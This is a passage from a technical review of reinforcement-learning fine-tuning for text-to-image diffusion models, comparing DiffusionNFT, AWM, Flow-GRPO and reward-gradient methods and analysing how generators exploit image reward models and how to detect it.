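Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, handle bad images differently. The letters NFT stand for negative-aware fine-tuning. They first convert the reward into a number $q$ between 0 and 1 by subtracting the prompt's average, dividing by a constant $Z$ and clipping:

$$q=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{Z},\,-1,\,1\Big)$$

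An average image gets 0.5. The method then blends the network in training, $v_\theta$, with a frozen older copy, $v_{\text{old}}$, in two ways:

$$v^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[q\,\lVert v^+-v\rVert^2+(1-q)\,\lVert v^--v\rVert^2\Big]$$

When the trained network's prediction $v_\theta$ moves away from the old prediction, $v^+$ moves in the same direction and $v^-$ moves in the opposite direction. Fitting $v^-$ to a bad image therefore pushes $v_\theta$ away from that image.

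Neither loss involves the steps that made the image. The training algorithm adds the noise itself, so it can compute the correct velocity for every noisy copy and fit the network to it by least squares. This doesn't require a Gaussian for each step or a ratio of step probabilities, so the sampler doesn't have to be random. (AWM's original objective has a ratio between the current network and the one that made the images, but it equals 1 in the on-policy setting that the practical algorithm uses.) A developer can generate images with an ODE or a faster high-order solver and store only the finished images and their scores. When Zheng and colleagues compared samplers, training on ODE images gave better results than training on SDE images, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.

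### How the two losses treat a bad image

Let $D=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$ be the change in the prediction, and let $d=v-v_{\text{old}}$ be the old network's error on this noisy copy. Expanding the squares and dropping terms that don't depend on $v_\theta$ gives

$$\text{AWM: } A\,\lVert D\rVert^2-2A\,D\cdot d\qquad\qquad \text{DiffusionNFT: } \beta^2\lVert D\rVert^2-2\beta A\,D\cdot d$$

where $A$ in the DiffusionNFT expression is $2q-1$, a clipped advantage between −1 and 1. At the start of a round $D$ is zero, and both losses push the prediction in the same direction. They differ in the squared term, which limits how far the prediction moves.

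Suppose the old network predicts a velocity of 0.70 for a pixel whose true velocity is 0.80. With $\beta=1$ and only this one noisy copy to fit, the losses have their minimum at these predictions:

| | Good image, $A=0.8$ | Bad image, $A=-0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.80 | No minimum |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.78 | 0.62 |

For the bad image, AWM's loss keeps falling as the prediction moves further away from it, so AWM relies on small updates to stay stable. DiffusionNFT always pulls the prediction back towards the old network's prediction with the same strength. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this pull. Zheng and colleagues found training stable with $\beta$ near 1 and sometimes used 0.1 to learn faster.

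Rewards collapsed almost at once when DiffusionNFT ran without its negative term. For language models, by contrast, training only on their good outputs remains a strong baseline. Replacing DiffusionNFT's old network with the trained one after every update gave fast early progress and then instability, while changing it very slowly made training slow. The best schedule let the old network follow the trained one closely at first and less closely later.

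Zheng and colleagues present "forward consistency" as a further advantage, meaning that the network's predictions continue to match the distribution of noisy images, whereas training on the sampler's steps can let the two drift apart. But the loss does not repair existing drift. If every image gets $q=0.5$, the loss is lowest at $D=0$, so the network keeps its old predictions even if they no longer match its own images.

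### Why a finished image is a better target

AWM and DiffusionNFT still give all noisy copies of an image the same final score. They learn faster than Flow-GRPO partly because their training target contains less noise. A Flow-GRPO update pulls the network's mean towards the next image in the trajectory, $x_{t-\Delta t}$, which is noisy, whereas AWM uses the finished image.

Xue, Ge and colleagues prove that, apart from errors due to the finite step size, the two kinds of target teach the same thing on average. Each gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$. The mean squared size of the estimate, per pixel value, is

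$$\frac{1}{t^2}\ \text{ from the finished image},\qquad \frac{1}{t^2-s^2\,\dfrac{(1-t)^2}{(1-s)^2}}\ \text{ from the next image at time } s$$

At $t=0.5$, the estimate from the finished image has a mean square of 4. The estimate from the next image has a mean square of 7.2 with ten equal steps and about 22 with forty. All these estimates have the same average, so the whole increase is variance. Smaller steps increase the variance because two neighbouring images differ by little more than fresh noise.

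Xue, Ge and colleagues checked the prediction by pretraining networks on two collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64. The networks trained on noisy targets learned more slowly. The proof assumes a sampler with about twice Flow-GRPO's usual noise, so the exact ratios don't apply to Flow-GRPO's usual setting.

### Two starting scores for the same generator

The GenEval results for DiffusionNFT start at 0.24, while those for Flow-GRPO start at 0.63, although both methods train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The difference comes from classifier-free guidance. A guided sampler runs the network with the prompt and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

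$$v_{\text{guided}}=v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big),\qquad s>1$$

Zheng and colleagues found that the untrained model scored 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. The Stepwise-Flow-GRPO experiments gave a similar unguided score of 0.28. Flow-GRPO uses guidance, whereas DiffusionNFT trains and generates without it.

DiffusionNFT's rise from 0.24 to 0.98 can't be compared directly with Flow-GRPO's rise from 0.63 to 0.95, because slightly more than half of DiffusionNFT's gain only recovers what guidance would have provided without training. The final scores are comparable, and DiffusionNFT reaches its score with half as many network calls per denoising step.

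### Speed and quality against Flow-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards (GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, CLIPScore and HPS) and compared it with published Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a single reward. ImageReward took no part in any of the training:

| Training | Guidance | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
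| None | Yes | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on text rendering | Yes | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Yes | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | No | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

The single DiffusionNFT model roughly matches each specialist Flow-GRPO model on the specialist's own task. Its higher ImageReward score is weaker evidence of better pictures, because ImageReward is a preference model much like two of the rewards DiffusionNFT was trained on, and the Flow-GRPO models were not trained on combined rewards.

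In separate runs on single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time. It reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Xue, Ge and colleagues report these speed-ups for AWM over Flow-GRPO:

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 16.5 times | – |
| Text rendering | 19.1 times | 8.5 times |
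| PickScore | 34.7 times | 6.8 times |

The caption of their GenEval plot gives 8 times instead of 16.5, so the exact figure is uncertain.

These ratios reflect more than the effect of the new losses. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, Flow-GRPO also spends compute on guidance. Khan and colleagues made Flow-GRPO itself ten times faster with settings that drop guidance and the KL penalty. A fair test has to treat guidance the same way for every method. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* turned guidance off in all its runs and still found that training with an AWM-type loss raised PickScore much faster than training with the loss behind Flow-GRPO. Part of the speedup is therefore real, but that part may be far smaller than 25 or 35 times.

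An ablation by Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the source of the improvement. As *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* summarises it, they varied the policy-gradient objective, the sampler and the way of estimating an image's likelihood, and the likelihood estimator had the largest effect. Flow-GRPO estimates likelihood from the chain of denoising steps. The pretraining loss offers an alternative that needs only the finished image, because, up to a constant, it bounds the negative log-likelihood:

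$$-\log p(x_0)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{t,x_1}\Big[\frac{1-t}{t}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2\Big]$$

AWM can be read as weighting this kind of estimate by the advantage. The ablation thus suggests developers should look at how a method estimates likelihood before adjusting its clipping or objective.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT's contrast between good and bad images to generators that predict an average velocity over a time interval.

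### Passing the reward's gradient back through the sampler

A black-box score measures how good an image is but gives no information about how to improve it. If the reward model is a neural network, its gradient provides that information. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023, use this gradient to train diffusion models.

With a deterministic sampler, the finished image is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so the chain rule applies to the entire process. Let $g_0=\nabla_{x_0}r$ be the gradient of the reward with respect to the finished image. Going back one step at a time,

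$$g_t=g_{t-\Delta t}-\Delta t\,\Big(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top}g_{t-\Delta t}$$

The vector $g_t$ measures how a small change in each value of the noisy image $x_t$ would affect the final score. Each step has its own vector, so there is no single number to divide among the steps. For the deterministic sampler, $g_t$ is exactly the slope of the value function.

Calculating the gradient requires the network's internal results from every step, which must be either stored, using a lot of memory, or recalculated. The gradient can also grow out of control. If each step enlarged it by 10%, it would be 2.6 times as large after ten steps and 117 times as large after fifty. Zheng and colleagues conclude that methods that use this gradient can train only the low-noise steps.

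The usual remedy is truncated backpropagation, which follows the gradient through only part of the trajectory:

- ReFL runs the sampler without recording gradients until a randomly chosen late step. It then predicts the clean image in one network call and differentiates only through that call.
- DRaFT can differentiate through the whole trajectory, but its truncated version, DRaFT-K, stops after the last $K$ steps.
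- AlignProp draws the number of steps at random, so training sometimes reaches further back. Like DRaFT, it saves memory by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights and by recalculating internal results when it needs them.

Truncation biases training towards what the late steps control, mostly texture rather than layout. The early steps change only because they share weights with the late steps.

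SRPO, or Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (2025), extends reward gradients to early steps without differentiating through a long chain. It takes a finished image, adds noise that it has kept on record, and asks the network to predict only a small part $\delta$ of that noise. The recorded noise accounts for the rest. With $\hat x_1$ as the network's noise prediction, the recovered image is

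$$\tilde x_0=\frac{x_t-\delta\,\hat x_1-(t-\delta)\,x_1}{1-t}=x_0+\frac{\delta}{1-t}\,(x_1-\hat x_1)$$

An ordinary one-step prediction has $\delta=t$. At $t=0.8$, it multiplies the network's error by 4, which produces the blurred images that reward models score incorrectly. With $\delta=0.1$ at the same $t$, the factor is 0.5, so the reward model receives a nearly intact image. The gradient passes through a single network call.

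SRPO also changes the reward. It scores the image twice, once with desirable words added to the prompt and once with undesirable words, and trains on the difference between the two scores. If the reward model gives saturated colours higher scores whatever the prompt, much of that bias should cancel.

### Fast learning and the reward model's flaws

Methods that use the gradient of the reward can learn quickly because they get a separate derivative for every value in an image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels gives them 786,432 derivatives, whereas a policy gradient gets only 24 scores from a group of 24 images.

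The same precision makes errors in the reward model easier to exploit. Suppose the score's derivative with respect to each pixel value has a magnitude of 0.001, and the generator shifts every value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score. The change is invisible, but to first order the score rises by 0.79. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by about 0.0009. Random sampling would almost never find the pattern of shifts that the reward gradient gives directly.

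Policy gradients also blur such patterns. Zheng and colleagues show that Flow-GRPO aligns the predicted velocity with noise weighted by the advantage, and they interpret this as an estimate of reward backpropagation. For Gaussian noise of strength $n$ added to an image $x$, the underlying identity is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+n\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+n\epsilon)\big]$$

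The left side can be computed from scores alone, and it equals the gradient of the reward averaged over noisy versions of the image. This averaging smooths away narrow peaks in the reward model but leaves broad tendencies, such as scoring bright colours highly, so black-box training can still exploit those tendencies.

The argument makes it plausible that reward gradients expose flaws sooner, but the main comparisons of these training methods don't provide controlled evidence. Zheng and colleagues compared DiffusionNFT with Flow-GRPO, and *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* leaves out reward-gradient methods because they need a different kind of feedback. A useful experiment would train the same generator on the same reward model with both kinds of method and compare held-out quality at equal proxy reward. Comparing at equal training time would be misleading because the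 faster method would have optimised the score further. The experiment would also have to vary truncation, since a method limited to the last steps can change only texture and may exploit it for that reason.

### A common account of the policy-gradient methods

*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* connects Flow-GRPO with AWM and DiffusionNFT through the slope of the value function. Flow-GRPO estimates this slope by multiplying the advantage by the random noise drawn at a step. AWM and DiffusionNFT use the old network's error on a noisy copy instead. If the old network predicts the true average velocity for its own images, then

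$$\nabla_{x_t}V(x_t)=-\frac{1-t}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x_0,c)\,\big(v-v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)\big)\,\Big|\,x_t\Big]$$

Credit assignment therefore still takes place, but through averaging over many images instead of an explicit division among steps.

The methods then differ in how they estimate the slope, how strongly they pull the network back towards its old predictions, and how they weight different times:

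| Method | Estimate of the slope | Pull towards the old network |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Advantage times the noise drawn at a step | Multiplied by the advantage; very large near $t=0$ |
| AWM | Advantage times the old network's error | Multiplied by the advantage |
| DiffusionNFT | Advantage times the old network's error | Constant |

The study measured the effects of the first two columns using four prompts, with 128 trajectories each and PickScore as the reward. With 40 denoising steps, the estimate from step noise had 13.8 times the variance of the estimate from the old network's error. Bias contributed less than 2% of the mean squared error in every case.

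However, training with the lower-variance estimate was unstable and failed when it used the weights that follow from the derivation. Those weights are proportional to $(1-t)/t$, which is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. With AWM's even weighting, the same estimate led to much faster learning than the original. The paper's abstract attributes the gap between the methods to variance reduction, but its experiment shows that the weighting matters just as much. The experiment also qualifies the finding of Choi and colleagues, since a good estimator can fail under bad weights. Weighting also affected stability in DiffusionNFT's ablations, where giving more weight to noisy times helped and weighting by $1-t$ caused collapse.

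The study's own method reduces variance further by averaging, for each noisy image, over all 24 finished images in the group, giving more weight to those that could plausibly have produced it. It learned text rendering twice as fast as AWM and three times as fast as DiffusionNFT. In three runs with PickScore, it averaged 23.56 after 72 GPU-hours, against 23.22 for DiffusionNFT. Using the new estimate without changing the weights made training more stable but lowered the score.

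A higher PickScore could result from reward hacking, so the study also asked eight people to judge images made from a pool of 30 prompts. They judged visual quality, agreement with the prompt and aesthetic appeal without knowing which method made each image. The study's own method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard (a Flow-GRPO variant that rescales the step ratios) 29.4%, and DiffusionNFT 19.2%.

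The paper doesn't report the number of judgements or any error bars. If each person had judged every prompt once and all 240 judgements were independent, the 22-point lead over GRPO-Guard would have a 95% margin of about 11 points. But people looking at the same pictures tend to agree. If they agreed completely, there would be only 30 independent results, and the margin would be about 31 points, which is larger than the lead.

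The panel also did not compare the trained models with the untrained generator. Its results are some evidence that people prefer the new method's images to those of two competitors, but they can't show that training on PickScore improved the images.

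## How generators exploit reward models and how it shows

Reward hacking means that the score rises while the images get worse. To make this exact, let $r$ be the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, and let $r^*$ be the quality that people want. Reward hacking has taken place between an earlier and a later version of the generator if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[r]>\mathbb{E}_{\text{earlier}}[r]\qquad\text{while}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{\text{later}}[r^*]<\mathbb{E}_{\text{earlier}}[r^*]$$

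In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference $r^*-r$ the proxy gap. Nobody can compute $r^*$ directly, so human judgement usually takes its place. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), for example, defines reward hacking as rising scores on images that people consider worse. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) had already demonstrated the effect under the name overoptimisation.

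The formula compares averages over single images, so it does not measure a loss of variety between them. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists a collapse in diversity alongside a fall in quality.

Whether training has made the generator worse also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. If training improves the images a lot and then damages them a little, the final generator is worse than its best checkpoint but still better than the untrained model. If the proxy reward itself collapses, the run has a different problem, such as failed clipping.

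### Five kinds of damage

Training on a preference model often gives images the same look whatever the prompt, and the look depends on the model. When Black and colleagues trained a generator on the LAION aesthetics predictor, its natural-looking pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings, probably because most of the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are artworks. HPSv3, a more recent preference model, has nearly the opposite effect. Su, Wang and colleagues found that a generator trained on it tended to make photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces (*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, 2026). Given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background, it made a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Hong, Kao and colleagues found that training on the older HPS model led to oversaturated colours and vivid backgrounds (*Understanding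 Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

A change of style isn't always an exploit. When Black and colleagues used LLaVA as the judge, the generated images began to look like cartoons. Black and colleagues give two possible reasons. Pictures of animals doing human activities may be mostly illustrations in the pretraining data, so a generator that followed the prompt better would produce cartoons anyway. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily than photographs, which would be a weakness in the scorer.

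Rewards that check for objects tend to produce bare scenes with the object in the centre, probably because an object is easier to detect when nothing surrounds it. Liang and colleagues observed missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures, sometimes very early in training. But checking for objects can also add clutter. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward that combined human preference with a checklist of requested content. When one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

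Distorted and duplicated parts depend less on which reward is used. Hong and colleagues found misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Errors like these appeared with every reward they tried.

Generators can also write text that misleads a vision-language judge. In Black and colleagues' counting task, with LLaVA as the judge, one picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the requested number, an error known as a typographic attack. Text can also appear without such a clear benefit. Ban and colleagues found garbled writing on a napkin in a picture whose prompt asked for no text. Rewarding legible lettering can also lead to what Wang and colleagues describe as gigantic text overlays.

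The fifth kind of damage is diversity collapse, in which different random seeds produce nearly the same image. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a form of reward hacking and introduces a benchmark for it, DivGenBench. Maximising the average score encourages this collapse even if the scorer rates every image correctly, because the scorer rates one image at a time and does not penalise repetition. For example, 24 copies of an image that scores 0.91 have a higher average than 24 different images that average 0.90.

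### Why a higher score stops meaning a better image

Every reward leaves something out, so a generator can exploit even a reward that is measured exactly. File size is the simplest example, because software can measure a JPEG's size exactly, however strange the image. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, the generator added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced nothing but noise, because the reward didn't include recognisable content.

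Preference models are supposed to cover overall quality, but many of them barely register how objects are arranged. Su and colleagues tested this by showing a scorer one image with two descriptions, one right and one wrong. Because the image stays the same, its style can't influence the choice. Guessing gives 50%:

| Scorer | Predicting human preferences | Position (WhatsUp) | Relations (CVBench) | Counting (CVBench) | Counting (CountBench) |
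|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 97.0% | 89.2% | 70.5% | 85.9% |

The three older scorers are close to guessing on position and relations, although they do better on one of the counting tests. HPSv3 is much stronger, but still weaker than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general vision-language model its developers built it from. Training on preferences made the model 10 points better at predicting people's choices and 11 points worse at judging position. Su and colleagues blame the training pairs. The two images in a pair usually differ in style, flaws and correctness at once, so a scorer can often predict the preferred one from style alone.

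They also split the score into two parts, which helps explain why one style spreads to every prompt:

$$r(x,c)=a(x)+b(x,c)$$

The score of image $x$ for prompt $c$ can be split into $a(x)$, the image's average score over many prompts, and $b(x,c)$, the remainder specific to that prompt. A generator can raise $a$ on every prompt by learning one style, but to raise $b$ it has to match each image to its prompt. Comparing a group of images made for the same prompt doesn't remove $a$, because the images still differ in style.

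Training also moves the generator away from the images the scorer learned from. People rated pictures from particular generators, and after a few thousand updates the model being trained can produce kinds of picture that were rare among them. The scorer still assigns these pictures scores, with few human ratings to support them. Wang and colleagues report that the proxy and true quality rise together early in training, until optimisation reaches images that the ratings barely cover.

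Selecting images with high scores also selects for the scorer's errors. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both Gaussian with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the highest-scoring image's lead over the mean in a group of 24 then comes from error. Later in training, the images may differ less in true quality. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to a third of the error's, only a tenth of the lead comes from true quality. The same fractions apply when an algorithm weights every image by its advantage.

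Purely random errors would still do little lasting harm, because the network can't learn to reproduce them. A reward model's errors are repeatable. If it overrates saturated colour today, it will overrate it in the next round as well, and the updates add up. (Updating the scorer alongside the generator doesn't guarantee a cure, since Wang and colleagues warn that the two can settle on shared errors.)

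A simple example shows how training on a reward with such an error can first improve images and then damage them. Let $s$ be the amount of colour saturation added in training, with true quality $2s-s^2$ and a proxy reward of $2s$. At $s=0.5$, true quality is 0.75 and the proxy is 1. True quality peaks at $s=1$ and falls back to zero by $s=2$, where the proxy has reached 4. Near the start, the two measures have almost the same slope, so testing the scorer on ordinary images would reveal little of the error.

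Ban and colleagues saw this pattern on FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters. They trained it directly on PickScore and, separately, on a reward model built from about five million human votes. In both cases the proxy score kept rising while actual quality soon levelled off and then fell, so even the large set of human votes didn't prevent the problem.

### One generator trained on four rewards

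Hong and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the effects of different rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, which means it generates an image one token at a time, as a language model generates text, and has no denoising steps. The results are therefore evidence about the rewards, but not about credit assignment in diffusion models.

They trained the version with one billion parameters for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

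- HPS;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector;
- a fine-tuned vision-language model, called ORM, that judges whether the image matches the prompt;
- HPS and the detector together.

Training on the detector or ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward, but human preference scores, aesthetic scores and DeQA, a measure of image quality, clearly fell. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for object composition and agreement with the prompt. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images remained oversaturated.

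The published curves for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. That collapse is a training failure, while the reward hacking appears earlier, in the published curves, where HPS rose as other measures fell.

Hong and colleagues call this mismatch between scores a direct sign of reward hacking. That is a little too strong, since the other scores are imperfect proxies too. Their own test of those scores gives a reason for caution. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing visible distortions, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

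| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

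With 202 pairs, the 95% margin around 50% is about 7 points, so HPS is indistinguishable from chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA (another quality measure) tend to rate the distorted images higher. Aesthetic Score could therefore fall even as distortions decrease.

The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, but when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times out of four. In GRPO, equal scores produce equal advantages, so such a reward usually puts no pressure on the generator to avoid distortions, whereas Aesthetic Score would push it towards them.

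### Adding a scorer for distortions

ArtifactReward is the scorer that Hong and colleagues built to fill this gap. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$r_{\text{artifact}}=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

They use about 200 labelled images to improve the question given to the model, without retraining it. In each round, a language model examines cases that the current wording gets wrong and proposes new versions, and the algorithm keeps those that best separate clean images from distorted ones. The question began as a single sentence about unrealistic artifacts. The final version mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

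Its accuracy on the pairs is 80%, well above ImageReward's 68%. However, Hong and colleagues don't say whether these pairs are separate from the images they used to improve the question, so its accuracy on new images could be lower.

They then added ArtifactReward to the training rewards and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o judges the images. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* repeats the experiment with the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro:

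| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.242 | 0.434 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.296 | 0.416 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.300 | 0.426 | 0.547 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.291 | 0.445 | 0.440 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.630 | 0.315 | 0.447 | 0.507 | 0.547 |
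| HPS + detector | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.596 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.577 | 0.647 | 0.334 | 0.478 | 0.521 | 0.588 |

On the small model, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58. Agreement with the prompt, which WISE calls consistency, hardly changed, and aesthetics fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour.

The table also gives mixed evidence that HPS training did damage. In GPT-4o's ratings, training on HPS alone improved the small model on all three measures. It lowered the larger model's realism and consistency while raising its aesthetics, which fits the definition of reward hacking. The larger model may have declined on those two measures because its images were much better to begin with.

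All the benchmark results come from automatic judges. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are both vision-language models, so they may miss the same flaws. A blinded human comparison would be stronger evidence that the distortions have become rarer.

### Preparing to check a training run

A developer should choose a fixed set of test prompts and initial noises, and generate images from them before training starts and at regular checkpoints. Using the same noise makes it easier to see what training has changed. Black and colleagues inspected their images in this way and, for each method, showed results from the last checkpoint before visible deterioration.

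Trained generators should be compared with the untrained model at its best settings. Su and colleagues used their own reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 50 iterations of DiffusionNFT, and it reached 61.5% on GenEval. That was higher than with the other reward models they tried, but below the 63% that the untrained generator reaches with classifier-free guidance.

### Tracking held-out scores

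A held-out score is not used in training, and it is most useful when it measures something the training reward omits. A developer can check object counts, positions, lettering and distortions after training on a preference model, whereas preference and realism are more important to check after training on a detector.

One preference model is a poor check for reward hacking of another. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and the LAION aesthetics predictor also uses CLIP's features. ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, but was also trained on people's choices between generated images. In Flow-GRPO, for example, training on PickScore raised ImageReward scores but lowered accuracy on GenEval, so someone tracking only ImageReward would have missed the loss.

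Reward models with different architectures can still share a weakness. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are all near chance at judging object positions, so their scores could all stay steady while the layouts got worse.

A fall in a held-out score can also mislead. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward with four prompts and used the LAION aesthetics predictor as the held-out measure. The aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" began to drop within 25,000 calls to the reward model, which they interpreted as overoptimisation. They may be right, but the predictor ignores the prompt, and a picture with four wolves could be less attractive than one with a single wolf. Finding out why the score fell requires looking at the images.

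General vision-language judges can assess many qualities at once, but they sometimes disagree on the basic question of whether training helped. Ban and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 to compare trained generators with the untrained ones on 1,000 prompts. A win rate above 50% means that the judge favoured the trained model:

| Generator and reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
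| FLUX.2-dev, Arena preference model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4, Arena preference model and checklist | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore and checklist | 52.4% | 45.1% |

The judges' results are opposite in all four cases, although Gemini's 50.7% is practically a tie. The third row is the most troubling because each result is clear, yet they differ by almost 18 points.

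A held-out score also loses its independence once a developer uses it to choose a checkpoint. For each FLUX.2 run, Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 prompts on which they reported its score. If all five were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would still be about 1.8 points too high on average. The shared prompts make the errors more alike, so the real effect is probably smaller. Using new prompts for the final test avoids this bias.

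### Comparing seeds for diversity

To measure diversity, generate $N$ images for one prompt from different seeds and turn each into a feature vector $f_i$ with an image encoder. The average distance between pairs is

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

A value of zero means all the vectors point in the same direction. But the average can hide clusters. Suppose four of eight images are identical, the other four are also identical, and the two groups have a cosine similarity of zero. Then $D$ is 0.57. Eight different images with a similarity of 0.43 between every pair have the same $D$.

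The Vendi score separates these cases. It puts the similarities in an $N\times N$ matrix, divides by $N$ and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The effective number of different images is then

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

This gives 2 for the clustered images and about 5.3 for the others.

Both measures depend on which differences the encoder captures. An encoder trained to recognise objects may give very similar vectors to a watercolour and a photograph of the same dog, while distortions and leftover noise can push vectors apart and be mistaken for variety. Diversity can also fall because the model follows prompts better, as when a model that used to draw three, four or five giraffes for a prompt about four learns to draw exactly four. It helps to measure diversity only among images that follow the prompt, with the same guidance strength before and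 after training.

Comparing seeds also misses a style shared by images from different prompts. A generator may vary the pose and setting of a portrait while making every face photorealistic and every background dark. Finding this requires comparing images across prompts, ideally with those from both generators side by side.

### Blinded human comparison

People should see two images for the same prompt, one from the model before reward training and one from the model after it, in random order and without knowing which is which. Asking separately about realism, agreement with the prompt and overall preference helps to identify what got worse.

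A 95% margin of error of ±5 percentage points around an even split requires about 384 independent judgements. Repeated judgements of the same images add less information. The results also depend on who the raters are. Those in *ExploreNet* (2026) were volunteer graduate students, whose tastes may differ from those of a product's users.

Ban and colleagues reached far more raters through Arena, a public leaderboard whose users vote on pairs of images without knowing which models made them. Their final FLUX.2-dev model, trained with a combined reward, scored 69 points above the original on the leaderboard, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The two automatic judges had given the final models win rates between 57% and 66%, so their estimates were reasonable in this case.

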